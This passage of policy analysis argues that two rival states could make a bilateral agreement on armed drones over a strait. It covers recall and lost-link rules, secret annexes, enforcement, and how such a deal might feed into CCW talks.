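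Two rival states could agree on a package for armed drones over a strait. It could contain the claims on area, recall and lost links set out earlier, with numbers chosen for that strait, and could apply in peacetime and lapse if war broke out. It could also provide for joint tests, sealed flight logs and inspections of firing circuits, and name the officers who must approve a first shot or call the other side after an incident.

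Secrecy is also easier to manage between two states. If an owner tells every CCW member its drones' lost-link time, 127 other governments will have it, including some that may be its enemies or may sell the information. If it tells one rival, only that rival can exploit the information, and the owner can demand the rival's figure in return. The two states could put the sensitive details in a secret annex and publish the rest, so that their citizens and neighbours know a deal exists.

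Enforcement is also simpler between two rivals. If one side's drones cross the line three times in a month, the other can stop sharing its flight logs or move its drones forward until the crossings end. In a treaty among 128 states, most members would have no drones nearby and nothing to withhold. Two rivals can also trade concessions on unrelated issues, such as fishing rights for a wider drone-free zone, which would be hard to arrange at the UN.

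A small deal has its own weaknesses. It does not bind the two states' allies or arms customers, so a third country's drone could enter the strait and start the crisis the two states had tried to prevent. An American president can usually make such an agreement without the Senate's consent, as Nixon did with the 1972 naval agreement, but a later president can drop it just as easily. The weaker state may have to accept inspections that the stronger one refuses. The two governments also have to be willing to talk, and they tend to be least willing when their drones are most likely to meet.

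Two rivals could test each other's recall systems without waiting for the CCW talks in Geneva. If they did so in 2027, the CCW could borrow their definitions and test methods before its mandate ends in 2028. Other states would then be debating a procedure that two rival navies had already used, although Russia could still refuse to put it in a written agreement.
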